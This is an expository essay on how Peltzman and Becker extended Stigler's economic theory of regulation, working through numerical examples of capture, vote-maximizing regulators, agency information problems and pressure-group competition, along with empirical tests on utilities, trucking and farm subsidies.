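# Peltzman's and Becker's extensions of Stigler's economic theory of regulation

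## Stigler's theory of regulation and the problems it left

The economic theory of regulation explains government control of an industry's prices, entry and conduct as the result of a political contest over wealth. George Stigler, of the University of Chicago, first stated it in full in 1971, arguing that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and profits from it. Sam Peltzman (1976) and Gary Becker (1983) kept his premise that regulation moves wealth between self-interested groups, but dropped the conclusion that one group takes everything. In Peltzman's model, the regulator divides the gains among groups to win votes, and in Becker's, the groups compete by spending on political pressure.

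### The public-interest view and the electricity study

Until about 1960, most economists who wrote on regulation held the public-interest view that governments regulate to correct market failures. Their standard case was the natural monopoly, an industry such as electricity supply in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Such a firm has no rival to hold its price down, so a public commission has to do it. Ideally the commission would set the price at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. In practice it settled for something near average cost, because political and legal obstacles made it hard to subsidize the difference. In the Chicago Booth Review (1993), Peltzman recalled that economists took it almost as given that utilities would charge much more without regulation, though nobody had checked.

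*What Can Regulators Regulate*, by Stigler and Claire Friedland (1962), tested whether state regulation affected electricity prices. Regulation had spread unevenly, and about a third of the American states still had none by 1920, so the two groups could be compared. Stigler and Friedland estimated how each state's electricity price depended on urbanization and income, which shift demand; fuel price and the share of hydroelectric power, which shift cost; and whether the state regulated electricity. Prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5 percent, and the difference was statistically weak. They wrote that the many acts of regulators were "conclusive proof, not of effective regulation, but of the desire to regulate" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023).

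The 5 percent figure was a mistake. Peltzman repeated the main regressions on Friedland's original data and found that Stigler and Friedland had miscoded the variable for regulation and used the wrong kind of logarithm. The corrected figures imply that regulation lowered the price by about a fourth and raised output by more than half, though the estimate remains statistically weak. But Jarrell (1978), in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, found that the states with competitive electricity markets were the first to regulate, and that prices and profits began to rise afterwards. The evidence on electricity settled little about that industry, but it led economists to measure the effects of regulation in others.

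In 1972 William Jordan surveyed a first wave of such studies and found a pattern. Regulation changed little in industries that were already monopolies, but it typically cut output and raised prices in industries where firms would otherwise have competed, such as transport. Both results suit the sellers. Economists now had a good deal of evidence for capture, the claim that a regulator serves the industry it regulates, but no explanation of why a democracy would allow it.

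### A market for the state's powers

Stigler's explanation begins with the state's exclusive right to coerce. *The theory of economic regulation* lists four uses of this power that an industry might want. The state can pay the industry a subsidy. It can keep out new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The state can also hamper substitutes and encourage complements, as butter producers would like it to suppress margarine. Finally, it can fix prices, which helps even an industry with closed entry if its members would otherwise undercut one another.

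Cash looks like the best of these, and Stigler tried to explain why industries so seldom ask for it. The quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year, when by his figures $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry as much. He argued that a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. The lawyer and economist Richard Posner found this explanation inadequate, pointing out in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) that the government could simply limit the grant to firms already in business on a given date. If he is right, the choice of such a wasteful method needs another explanation. Becker later put waste at the centre of his model.

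In return for these favours, an industry gives a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources such as campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler suspected that much of the payment to individual legislators was less direct, and thought this was why so many of them were lawyers. Because everyone employs lawyers, an industry could conveniently reward a congressman by sending business to his firm. A party that kept too much of the proceeds would lose office to one that demanded less.

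Stigler had to explain why regulation can favour an industry when consumers have far more votes. Part of his answer is that voters reasonably remain ignorant of many measures. A traveller choosing between train and plane decides one thing, at a time that suits her, and bears the result. A voter decides rarely, on many policies at once, and her vote will almost certainly not change the outcome, so it is not worth her time to study a measure that costs her a few dollars. A legislator who opposes the measure therefore gets little thanks from voters, while the industry he has disappointed will work hard to replace him.

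The rest of the answer concerns organization, and an invented example shows the amounts involved. In a small town, a taxi ride costs $10 to provide, including the ordinary return a firm needs to stay in business, and competition among five firms brings the fare down to $10. At a fare of *p* dollars, residents take 20,000 − 1,000*p* rides a year, so at $10 they take 10,000. Some of them would have paid almost $20. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for a good and what they do pay. Here it is ½ × $10 × 10,000 = $50,000 a year.

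Now the city council bars new cabs and fixes the fare at $15, the level at which the firms earn most. Rides fall to 5,000. The firms collect $5 above cost on each ride, or $25,000 in all. This is rent, which is income beyond what it takes to keep a firm or worker in an activity. Consumer surplus falls to $12,500, so the riders lose $37,500, but the firms gain only $25,000. The other $12,500 is deadweight cost, the part of the losers' loss that nobody gains. It comes from rides that no longer take place, though they were worth more than $10 to somebody.

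If the town has 5,000 riders, each of them loses $7.50 a year, while each firm gains $5,000. Suppose a campaign at city hall costs either side $4,000. The riders could cover it by paying eighty cents each, but one rider's eighty cents wouldn't change the outcome, and if the others pay, she gets the lower fare anyway. Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys what a group wins without helping to pay for the effort. A taxi firm, by contrast, could pay the whole $4,000 alone and still come out $1,000 ahead.

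Stigler took this part of the argument from then-recent work on groups, above all that of the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) denied that people with a common interest will naturally act on it. In a large group they will not, even if all are rational and agree on the goal, unless somebody coerces them or offers each member a separate reward for taking part. A few large firms can often act together without either. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He argued that a single industry has an outsized influence on its own tariff or tax loophole, but that business as a whole is a large group like any other and had failed to stop progressive taxation.

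Together, the steps favour a compact group with a large stake per member, usually the producers. However, Stigler thought the costs of politics would shut out most of the very smallest industries.

### The case of truck weights

Stigler's best evidence came from limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. He asked who stood to gain from them. Farmers owned nearly a million trucks and wanted heavy ones allowed. Railroads wanted strict limits, especially where freight travelled short distances, because trucks were outcompeting them there. The general public worried about damage to the highways, but less so where the surface was good. The railroads' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the train, could carry 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station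 could carry 14,000.

Stigler related truck weight limits in 48 states to the number of trucks per 1,000 farm workers, the average length of a rail haul and the share of highways with a high-quality surface. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had the effect he expected, and together they accounted for half of the variation between states. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the fit was only half as good, and the effect of road surface was weak.

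These results are also consistent with a public-interest explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report Daniel Carpenter's objection that thinly settled states may have both long rail hauls and fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety could produce the same correlation. The case is also an odd example for the thesis that industries acquire their own regulation, because the limits regulated truckers and served their competitors. And since the limits varied with the strength of both farmers and railroads, they look more like a compromise between the two groups than a rule that one group obtained for itself.

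Stigler's other test, on the dates at which states began to license barbers, pharmacists and other occupations, gave his theory less support. He expected larger and more urban occupations to be licensed earlier, but more than half of the coefficients were not significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. Posner, writing in 1974, knew of only three studies that had tested Stigler's theory as distinct from the general idea that interest groups matter, and he thought only the one on trucks clearly supported it.

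### One winner, an unknown seller and some favoured customers

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Peltzman described Stigler's theory as an auction with many bidders, in which the highest bidder wins the right to tax everyone else. But Stigler himself wrote that not every large industry gets all it wants, and he listed ways politics reduces a cartel's profits. Small firms get more than their share. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 percent. Public procedure is slow and costly. Powerful outsiders also get a hearing, which is why railroads had trouble closing lines that lost money.

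These remarks are shrewd, but they do not follow from the theory. In the taxi town, Stigler's argument explains why the firms beat the riders. Under pure capture, in which the regulator serves only the industry, the fare would be $15. If the council stops at $13, the argument does not explain why, and it gives no reason to have expected $13 rather than $11.

Stigler's theory is incomplete on the supply side of the market for regulation. Peltzman noted in his 1993 essay that Stigler's suppliers are "unspecified political actors", with no distinction between legislators, executives and the regulators they appoint. They accept votes, money and future jobs, but Stigler never specified what they maximize. Without that, there is no way to weigh the last dollar of rent for the firms against the anger of the riders who pay it.

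Another problem concerned customers. *Taxation by Regulation* (Posner 1971), published in the same year and journal as Stigler's article, pointed out that regulated firms often provide some services at a loss, sometimes indefinitely, and cover the loss with profits from other services. Under this practice, called cross-subsidy, some customers pay more than their service costs so that others can pay less relative to cost. Suppose a bus trip within a city costs $10 to provide and a trip to an outlying village costs $18, with equal numbers of each, and the regulator sets a single fare of $14. The company breaks even because the $4 profit on each city trip covers the $4 loss on each village trip.

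Neither of the established views accounts for this. Competition would not produce it, since a rival could offer the city trip for $11 and take the business that pays for the village service. A regulator who wanted only to protect the company would not make it serve the village. Posner concluded that regulation had a further purpose, to tax some customers and subsidize others without going through the public budget. On this reading, the barrier against new firms, which Stigler saw as the benefit the industry gained from regulation, also makes it possible to keep collecting the tax. The motive is less clear. Chakravorti and Spiegel mention a sense of equity, a wish to see everyone served, and the possibility that the subsidized customers are the stronger political base.

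Posner emphasized political strength. In 1974 he summarized his 1971 article as arguing that much regulation may come from coalitions in which the industry gets some monopoly profit, an organized group of customers gets lower prices or better service, and unorganized consumers pay for both. Stigler could have accepted much of this, because his theory allows any well-organized group to win, including customers. The sharing of gains is the problem for his theory. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads and trucking, was the favourite example of a captured agency. Yet it also made railroads keep capacity they did not need, which Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, called a huge tax on their owners for the benefit of a few shippers.

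Posner complained more generally that the theory was "spongy". Economists could explain why a concentrated industry obtained regulation by saying that its few members could organize easily, and why farmers or barbers obtained it by saying that they had many votes and needed the state's help more because they were too numerous to form a private cartel. Both explanations are plausible, but an economist who can use either cannot predict which industries will succeed.

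Peltzman wrote in 1976 that dissatisfaction with some of Stigler's conclusions had led him to write his paper, and that Stigler was dissatisfied with them too. He reported that he and Stigler had come to the view at the same time that regulatory agencies "will not exclusively serve a single economic interest."

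## Peltzman's vote-maximizing regulator

Peltzman turned this view into a model and presented it in January 1976, at a Chicago conference for Stigler's 65th birthday. He mainly changed how the regulator behaves. As the economist Randall Kroszner puts it in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, Stigler's regulators passively receive what industries offer, while Peltzman's consider their political futures and can assemble coalitions. Peltzman assumed that regulators seek only the largest possible majority. He thought a regulator would still want more votes after reaching 51 percent, because a bigger majority brings a safer job, more favours to trade and more deference from the committees that set budgets.

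### Stigler's argument as an equation

Stigler had left his theory in words, so Peltzman began by writing it out. Of *N* voters, a policy benefits *n* and taxes the rest, usually through a high price. The regulator's majority is

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

where *f* is the chance that a beneficiary gives support and *h* the chance that a loser opposes. A voter who knows nothing about the policy stays at home or votes at random, and so counts as zero. The chance of support rises with each beneficiary's gain, after the group has paid to organize itself and to campaign among the losers. The chance of opposition rises with the tax and falls with the campaign money spent per loser.

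Suppose a policy in a town of 1,000 voters benefits 100 and taxes 900. If the probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator, *f*, is 0.6 and the probability that a taxed voter opposes the regulator, *h*, is 0.05, the majority is 60 − 45 = 15 votes. If the taxed voters were twice as likely to notice and object, the majority would be 60 − 90 = −30, and the regulator would have to tax fewer people or tax them less.

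The regulator chooses how many people to favour, how much to transfer to them and how much campaign money to ask of them in return. Peltzman confirmed Stigler's view that ignorance keeps the winning group small. When losers rarely vote in response to their losses, the regulator gains votes by taxing many people, and when winners rarely vote in response to their gains, the regulator gains votes by giving each of them more. But Peltzman found it less certain that the cost of organizing also keeps the group small, as Stigler had argued. A higher cost makes a large group less attractive, but it also leaves the group with less to spend on reducing the losers' opposition. Because a smaller campaign works better on fewer losers, this second effect favours a larger winning group. Stigler's conclusion holds only if the first effect is larger.

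The equation also implies that even a group that wins all the benefits gets less than a private cartel would, a result Stigler had mentioned only in passing. In the invented taxi town, the firms earn most at a fare of $15. If the council cuts the fare to $14.90, the five firms together lose $10 a year, because extra rides almost make up for the lower fare, while the riders gain $505. The council will make that cut even if it sees riders only as potential opposing votes. In general, a regulator raises the tax until the votes gained from another dollar of transfer equal the votes lost in collecting it. At the price that maximizes the cartel's profit, a further increase brings in no more money but still loses votes, so the regulator must stop below that price. Peltzman pointed out that this would be true even if organizing and campaigning were free.

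The model so far assumes that all members of a group share one interest and fare alike. But a regulator who can set different prices for different customers will often do so, and this may move some members of the losing group to the winning side.

### A choice between price and profit

In the general model, both producers and consumers have votes to give, and the regulator divides wealth between them by setting a price and controlling entry. Peltzman wrote support as a function M(p, π), the net votes a regulator receives at price *p* and industry profit π. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises. He assumed that each further dollar of profit wins fewer votes than the last, and each further increase in price loses more. He also assumed no envy between the groups, so consumers object to the price they pay but not to the profit itself.

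The regulator cannot choose price and profit separately, because demand and cost tie them together. Peltzman wrote this link as π = f(p, c), where *c* is production cost and *f* now stands for the profit function instead of a chance of support. Plotted against price, profit forms a hill. It is zero at the competitive price, reaches its peak at the monopoly price and then falls as customers give up the product. The regulator wants the point on the hill with the most support, which satisfies

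−M_p / f_p = M_π

Here M_p is the change in support from a small rise in price, f_p is the change in profit from the same rise, and M_π is the support won by one more dollar of profit. The left side is the support lost by raising the price just enough to earn the firms another dollar. The regulator should raise the price if that loss is smaller than the gain on the right side, and lower it if the loss is larger.

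At the profit-maximizing price, f_p is zero, so raising the price further would lose votes without adding to the firms' profit. The regulator therefore sets a lower price, unless consumers' votes do not depend on the price. In that special case M_p is zero, the regulator chooses the profit-maximizing price, and the result is pure capture. In the opposite special case, pure consumer protection, extra profit wins no votes and the regulator lowers the price until the firms only just stay in business.

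### The political wealth effect

An illustration with invented numbers makes the choice concrete. Consumers buy 10 − *p* units, each unit costs $2 to produce, and support is

M = ln π + 2 ln(10 − p)

The natural logarithms (ln) provide the diminishing returns. Consumer surplus in this market is ½(10 − p)², so the formula gives a 1 percent change in profit the same political weight as a 1 percent change in consumer surplus. Support is greatest at a price of $4, where another dollar of profit adds 1/12 of a unit of support and the price increase needed to earn it removes the same amount by reducing consumer surplus.

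Now the firms have to pay a fixed cost of $10, which does not depend on how much they sell.

| | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $2 | $0 | $32 |
| Regulation | $4 | $12 | $18 |
| Monopoly | $6 | $16 | $8 |
| Regulation, with the fixed cost | $5 | $5 | $12.50 |
| Monopoly, with the fixed cost | $6 | $6 | $8 |

A monopolist would keep the price at $6, since no other price earns more, and bear the whole $10. If the regulator kept the price at $4, profit would be only $2, and another dollar of profit would gain half a unit of support, six times the support it would lose among consumers. The regulator therefore raises the price to $5. Profit falls by $7 instead of $10, and consumers lose $5.50. These losses total $12.50 because the higher price also creates $2.50 of deadweight cost.

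The political wealth effect is the regulator's tendency to share any change in the total surplus among all the groups whose support counts. Peltzman compared it with the way a household spends its income. A family that becomes poorer usually cuts back on several things, and a regulator with less surplus to hand out buys less support from both producers and consumers. He used a fixed cost to isolate the effect, because a rise in the cost of each unit also makes a higher price more profitable, even without a regulator, and so pushes the price in the same direction as the wealth effect.

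When demand changes, they push in opposite directions. Suppose demand in the illustration grows to 14 − *p*, while the fixed cost and the way support depends on profit and consumer surplus stay the same. A monopolist would raise the price from $6 to $8, and profit would rise from $6 to $26. The regulated price rises only from $5 to about $5.60, because the regulator uses part of the new surplus to keep it down, and profit rises from $5 to about $20.

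### Slumps and booms

Peltzman concluded from this that regulation tends to favour producers in depressions and consumers in expansions. He thought this explained some apparent contradictions in American law. The antitrust laws are supposed to protect competition, yet during the Depression the National Recovery Administration helped industries to limit it, and the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 protected small shops from the discounts that chain stores could obtain. These policies are consistent if the political purpose of such laws changes with economic conditions. He expected tariffs to follow the same pattern, with freer trade when demand grows or costs fall.

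Regulated prices often stay unchanged for long periods. Peltzman expected this to happen more after a change in demand than after a change in cost, because the two forces offset each other only when demand changes. He also warned against taking high profits as a sign of capture. In the model, when costs fall, the regulator divides the gain between firms, as profit, and customers, as a lower price. The most profitable regulated firms should therefore tend to have the lowest prices.

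Evidence for the slump-and-boom prediction was thin. Peltzman cited Stigler and Friedland's estimates that regulation had no effect on electricity prices in 1912 but lowered them by about 10 percent in 1937, which would fit a growing industry whose regulators gradually gave more weight to consumers' interests. But 1937 was hardly a boom year, and Peltzman later found mistakes in the study's main regressions.

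A public-spirited government might also ease rules in a slump. *Should Regulation Be Countercyclical?*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives qualified support to weakening regulation in downturns and strengthening it in upturns to steady employment, under the narrow conditions in which taxes and monetary policy do not work well. So relaxing rules in recessions does not by itself show that regulators are looking for votes.

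### Do regulated shares carry less risk?

The prediction about risk is easier to test, because share prices are public. If a regulator softens the effect of every change in cost and demand, the company's profits and value should vary less. Economists pay most attention to the part of this risk that investors cannot avoid by holding many different shares. They measure it by beta, the typical percentage change in a share's price when the market moves by 1 percent.

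Peltzman made a rough check with annual share-price indexes, using industrial companies as the market. For railroads, beta fell from about 0.7 in the sixteen years before federal regulation began in 1887 to 0.56 in the sixteen years after. For utilities, it fell from 0.67 to 0.60, with 1907, when New York began to regulate them, as the dividing line. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but neither is statistically significant, and the railroad estimates have standard errors of roughly 0.2, larger than the drop. He had found a substantial fall in the risk of drug company shares after new regulation of their products. But he saw no general pattern among the regulated industries of his day, since utility shares were among the least risky on the market and airline shares among the most.

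Later studies give the prediction partial support. Davidson, Rangan and Rosenstein (1997), in *Regulation and Systematic Risk in the Electric Utility Industry*, found the expected effect on American electric utilities, but only in years when input prices were rising. The model also implies an effect when costs fall, since the regulator should then take away part of the gain. Binder and Norton (1999), in *Regulation, Profit Variability and Beta*, argued that many earlier tests were biased because beta depends on several other things that regulation also changes. Holding those constant, they found evidence that regulation protects firms as Peltzman expected.

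The form of regulation matters too. *Regulatory Structure and Risk and Infrastructure Firms* (Alexander, Mayer and Weeds, 1996), an international comparison for the World Bank, found that investors bear most of this unavoidable risk under price caps and least under rate-of-return regulation. A price cap sets a maximum price for some years, so the firm has to absorb any rise in its costs until the next review. Rate-of-return regulation adjusts the price so that the firm can earn a permitted return. A model in which the regulator resets the price whenever conditions change therefore fits rate-of-return regulation much better than price caps.

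Barcelos and Bueno (2012), in *A Multivariate CAPM Approach to Regulatory Risks in Securities Markets*, reported evidence from Brazil against Peltzman's prediction. A new framework for the electricity industry in 2004 raised the betas of electricity companies, and two changes in telecommunications rules did not lower betas. However, they looked at the two months on either side of each change, when investors may have been unsure what the new rules would mean, whereas Peltzman's claim is about firms under settled regulation. They also compared regulated with unregulated companies, but they counted finding no difference as evidence of regulatory risk, so imprecise estimates alone could lead to that conclusion.

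A clear fall in risk would be evidence against pure capture, because a regulator who served only the industry would always choose the monopoly price, and profits would vary as much as a monopolist's. But it would not establish the regulator's motive, because a commission that simply sets price equal to average cost would stabilize profits even more. In the illustration, such a commission would raise the price from $2 to about $3.55 when the fixed cost was added, and profit would be zero before and after.

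### What the model takes for granted

Nobody observes the support function. In the illustration, the weight of 2 on the consumers' term was arbitrary. If it were 6, the regulated price without the fixed cost would be $3, and if it were zero, the price would be $6. Every price between $2 and $6 is consistent with some weight, so the price alone cannot refute the model.

Peltzman accepted this and defended it by analogy with consumer tastes. Economists cannot say why one person likes coffee and another tea. They take tastes as given and predict how people will respond to changes in prices or incomes, and this has worked well. He proposed to treat political power the same way, leaving open who has how much of it and asking how regulation changes when costs and demand change.

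The analogy is reasonable if the balance of power stays the same while economic conditions change. In a deep slump it may shift, because firms fail, workers lose their jobs and organize, and a government may lose office. If regulators then favour producers, the cause could be a smaller surplus or a shift in influence, and an economist who cannot observe each group's political weight will find it hard to tell which.

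Peltzman admitted in his last footnote that some assumptions about power are unavoidable. Stigler had pointed out to him that the model assumes which groups the regulator deals with. It doesn't explain why a transfer should take place between electricity producers and their customers rather than between electricity producers and peanut vendors. In the same footnote, Peltzman conceded that most of his results depend on the regulator wanting to give both sides more when there is more to give, which follows from the assumption that the groups' reactions are independent. If voters instead blamed badly run firms for a slump and resented a price increase most when profits were low, the regulator might hold the price down when Peltzman expected it to rise.

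Peltzman's regulator is also a simplification. He treated regulation as if people voted on it directly, reasoning that voters will judge legislators and executives by how their appointees perform. The model therefore combines the legislature, the executive and the agency into a single actor who knows the industry's costs. In practice a firm knows its own costs best, the agency knows something about them, and the legislature depends on what the agency reports.

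### An agency with something to hide

Laffont and Tirole (1988) based a rival account on that difference in knowledge. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* describes a firm, an agency that regulates it and a Congress that oversees both. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and in both cases its managers can lower costs through effort, which they dislike. Congress sees the final cost but not the managers' effort. The agency sometimes discovers which type the firm is. It can then give Congress the evidence or say that it found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence.

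An efficient firm gains when Congress doesn't know how efficient it is, because it can pretend to be inefficient and make less effort. Suppose that effort *e* costs the managers e²/2 and that, before any effort, the efficient firm's cost per unit is $2 lower than an inefficient firm's. If Congress expects an inefficient firm to make an effort of 5, the efficient firm can reach the same cost with an effort of 3. It saves 12.5 − 4.5 = $8, which it keeps as rent. The firm would gladly share this rent with an agency that kept quiet about its efficiency. Cash bribes are rare, but officials may hope for a later job in the industry.

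Laffont and Tirole showed that Congress has two defences against bribery. It can reward the agency for producing evidence, so that the agency no longer gains by staying silent. It can also make silence less valuable to the firm by asking for less effort from a firm that appears inefficient. If it asks for 4 instead of 5, the efficient firm's rent drops from $8 to $6. Contracts therefore come closer to simply repaying costs, firms have less reason to economize, and prices are higher when Congress lacks information. The threat of a bribe makes regulation worse even though no bribe is paid, and it leaves the efficient firm poorer than it would be if it could not influence the agency. In Stigler's and Peltzman's theories, by contrast, political influence helps the group that has it.

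The model also changes which groups have influence. In Peltzman's model, producers and consumers push the price in opposite directions. Laffont and Tirole considered a factory whose output pollutes the area around it. An inefficient factory produces less when Congress is uninformed, so local environmentalists may want the agency to hide what it knows. The firm wants the same for its own reasons, which adds to the pressure on the agency. If Congress must keep the factory running, better-organized environmentalists even increase the firm's rent. The factory's customers want more output, which concealment cannot give them, so they have no influence on the agency however well they organize.

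This explains things that a model with a single vote-seeking regulator cannot, such as why legislatures limit their own agencies' discretion. But Laffont and Tirole assumed that Congress wants only to maximize the total welfare of consumers, the firm and the agency. They called this an oversimplification, since interest groups also influence members of Congress. Their model has no elections, and it does not explain why a legislature would favour producers or consumers.

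## Becker's competition among pressure groups

In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), Becker explained taxes, subsidies and regulations as the result of a contest between groups that spend money and time to influence policy. His government has no aims, whereas Peltzman's regulator wants votes and Laffont and Tirole's Congress wants the greatest total welfare. In *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (2008), the agricultural economist David Bullock compared Becker's government to a machine that takes in the groups' efforts and produces a policy, with elections, legislators and agencies all somewhere inside.

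### Two groups and one budget

In the simplest version, one group pays a tax and another receives it as a subsidy. The budget has to balance, so the same sum *T* leaves the taxpayers and reaches the recipients. But the taxpayers lose more than *T*, because they also change their behaviour to avoid the tax, for instance by working less. The recipients gain less than *T*, because they change their behaviour to qualify for more of the subsidy. If D_t and D_s are the deadweight costs on the two sides, then

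taxpayers' loss = T + D_t(T)

recipients' gain = T − D_s(T)

Becker assumed that each additional dollar transferred causes more waste than the last. His model also applies to regulation if *T* stands for the burden that a rule, such as a high fixed taxi fare, puts on customers to benefit firms.

Both groups try to change *T* by producing pressure, the political effort that a group makes with its members' money and time. Free riding makes pressure more expensive, since a group has to spend part of its budget on getting reluctant members to contribute. The influence function then turns the pressures of all groups into taxes and subsidies. Becker and Casey Mulligan wrote it this way in a chapter of Hall and Khoo's *Essays on Government Growth* (2021):

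T = F(θA, λB)

Here *A* is what taxpayers spend on politics, *B* is what recipients spend, and θ and λ measure how effective each group's spending is. Pressure from taxpayers lowers *T* and pressure from recipients raises it, with diminishing returns for both groups. Because there is only one *T*, one group can gain influence only if the other loses the same amount.

Each group takes the other's spending as given and keeps spending until another dollar on politics returns exactly one dollar:

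−θF_A(1 + D_t′) = 1

λF_B(1 − D_s′) = 1

F_A and F_B are the changes in *T* from one more unit of pressure by taxpayers and by recipients, and D_t′ and D_s′ are the waste on the last dollar transferred. Taxpayers save more than a dollar by stopping that transfer, while recipients gain less than a dollar by securing it, so waste gives taxpayers a stronger reason than recipients to exert pressure.

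### What decides the size of the transfer

An invented contest shows how this works. At most $100 million can change hands, and the recipients get a fraction equal to their share of all the pressure:

T = 100 × λB / (θA + λB)

In the first row of the table, the groups are equally effective and nothing is wasted. In the next three rows, each dollar transferred costs the taxpayers $1.20 and is worth 80 cents to the recipients.

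| $ million | Taxpayers spend | Recipients spend | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waste | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Waste on both sides | 28.8 | 19.2 | 40.0 |
| Waste, recipients twice as effective | 29.4 | 19.6 | 57.1 |
| Waste, both groups twice as effective | 28.8 | 19.2 | 40.0 |
| A useful policy | 24.0 | 36.0 | 60.0 |

Deadweight cost leads the taxpayers to spend more on political pressure and the recipients to spend less, so the transfer shrinks from $50 million to $40 million. One of Becker's main propositions is that a rise in deadweight cost reduces the subsidy in this way. This effect gives the losers from a policy some protection even when they are badly organized, because their loss per dollar transferred grows as the transfer grows.

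The table also shows that a group's success depends on its effectiveness relative to its opponents'. When both groups become twice as effective, the outcome stays the same. Stigler and Olson had stressed how badly large groups suffer from free riding, but in Becker's model a group with a serious free-riding problem can still win if the other side has a worse one.

The number of taxpayers also matters because spreading a tax over more people reduces the waste it causes. Suppose a tax of *x* dollars per person wastes *x*²/100 dollars per person. Raising $1,000 from 100 people takes $10 from each and wastes a total of $100, while raising it from 1,000 people takes $1 from each and wastes only $10. The larger group has less reason to resist, so recipients do better when many people pay, even if those people organize perfectly.

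In the last row, the policy creates value. Each dollar costs the taxpayers a dollar but is worth $1.50 to the recipients, as spending on flood defences might be. The recipients now have more to gain than the taxpayers have to lose, so the transfer rises to $60 million. Becker's theory could therefore explain both why governments correct market failures and why they favour the powerful. Becker and Mulligan gave the example of an invading army, which makes defence spending more valuable and so easier to get through the political process.

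Usefulness gives a policy an advantage but does not guarantee it more support than a wasteful one. If the recipients of the wasteful subsidy were four times as effective as the taxpayers at exerting pressure, they would obtain about $73 million, more than the useful policy attracts when the groups are evenly matched.

### A farm subsidy that leaves everybody poorer

Bullock applied Becker's contest to a market for a farm product. Without politics, farmers sell 130 units at $2.60 each. The government can subsidize every unit, and consumers pay the taxes that fund it. At the contest's equilibrium, the subsidy is about 61 cents a unit. Farmers receive $2.84 a unit, consumers pay $2.24, and output rises to 154 units.

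| | Farmers | Consumers and taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the subsidy | +$34.55 | −$41.93 |
| Spending on politics | −$50.15 | −$41.27 |
| Total | −$15.60 | −$83.20 |

The farmers get their subsidy but still end up $15.60 worse off than if nobody had been able to spend on politics. They keep spending because stopping alone would be worse. Under Bullock's influence function, if only the consumers applied pressure, a tax on the crop would replace the subsidy, and the tax that is best for consumers would cost the farmers about $41. The consumers likewise would lose about $100 instead of $83 if they alone stopped spending.

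Bullock chose the numbers in his influence function, so his result shows what can happen in Becker's model but does not estimate what actually happens. In the hypothetical contest above, the recipients of the wasteful subsidy gain $12.8 million after paying for their campaign.

Efficient redistribution is Becker's claim that political competition favours the methods of transfer that waste least. It concerns only the choice of method. Bullock's simulated subsidy wastes $7.38 because it draws extra resources into farming. If the government held output at 130 units and paid farmers about 27 cents extra on each, they would still gain $34.55, but consumers would lose $34.55 instead of $41.93. Bullock and Salhofer (2003), in *Judging agricultural policies*, explain that this combination of a quota and a guaranteed price wastes nothing in the crop's own market, as long as the government can raise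 the money without doing damage elsewhere.

If Becker is right, the farmers should accept such a change and the consumers should press for it. But even if the least wasteful method wins, the political process as a whole can remain very wasteful, because the two groups can still spend heavily on fighting over how much to transfer. In the simulation, they spend $91.42 on politics, about twelve times what the subsidy itself wastes.

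Bullock also examined how the equilibrium changes when the subsidy becomes more efficient. This happens when farmers cannot easily expand production, for example because land is scarce, so the subsidy leads to little unwanted output. Pencil makers, by contrast, could expand almost without limit, and a guaranteed high price for pencils would mostly lead to unwanted pencils. Bullock suggested that this may be why governments support crop prices more often than the prices of industrial goods.

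As Becker's proposition implies, the total transfer rises with efficiency. When the elasticity of supply is 1.62, meaning that a 1 percent higher price raises output by 1.62 percent, farmers gain $39.20. At the lower elasticity of 0.85, they gain $49.98. But the subsidy on each unit falls slightly, from 61.4 cents to 59.3 cents, because a smaller payment delivers more to the farmers. An economist who looked only at subsidy rates could wrongly conclude that the proposition had failed.

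Becker's rule of thumb that waste is lower when supply and demand respond less to price also has exceptions. With a production subsidy, waste is lower when demand responds more to price, because buyers will take the extra output without a large fall in price.

### Tests on farm programmes

Stigler's oil quotas look like a counterexample to efficient redistribution, since by his figures they cost consumers at least twice the cash that would have satisfied the industry. Becker and Mulligan answered this kind of objection by pointing out that cash transfers also have economic costs, because governments fund them through taxes that discourage work and people change their behaviour to receive them. They are right in general, but their argument reconciles the oil quotas with efficient redistribution only if giving the industry a dollar in cash would have cost the public at least two dollars.

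Most of the systematic tests concern agriculture, where governments support many products in different ways. In *Causes of U.S. Farm Commodity Programs* (1987), Bruce Gardner compared how much American price supports had protected different commodities since the 1930s. He reported that the costs of producing pressure and the deadweight cost of the transfer both helped explain the differences.

Gardner later summarised these results more cautiously in *The Political Economy of U.S. Export Subsidies for Wheat* (1996). Products whose supply or demand responded strongly to price did get less protection, in line with Becker's argument about waste. But most of the variation between commodities remained unexplained, and neither the number of producers nor their geographical concentration made a clear difference. By his figures for 1984–87, for example, the 352,000 wheat growers gained the equivalent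 of 48 percent of their crop's market value from government programmes, while the 43,000 cotton growers gained only 19 percent.

Gardner also found that a recent fall in price helped a product get support, as Peltzman's model predicts. The pattern of waste is consistent with explanations other than Becker's. De Gorter and Swinnen noted that a model in which politicians seek voters' support, without any lobbying, gives several of the same results.

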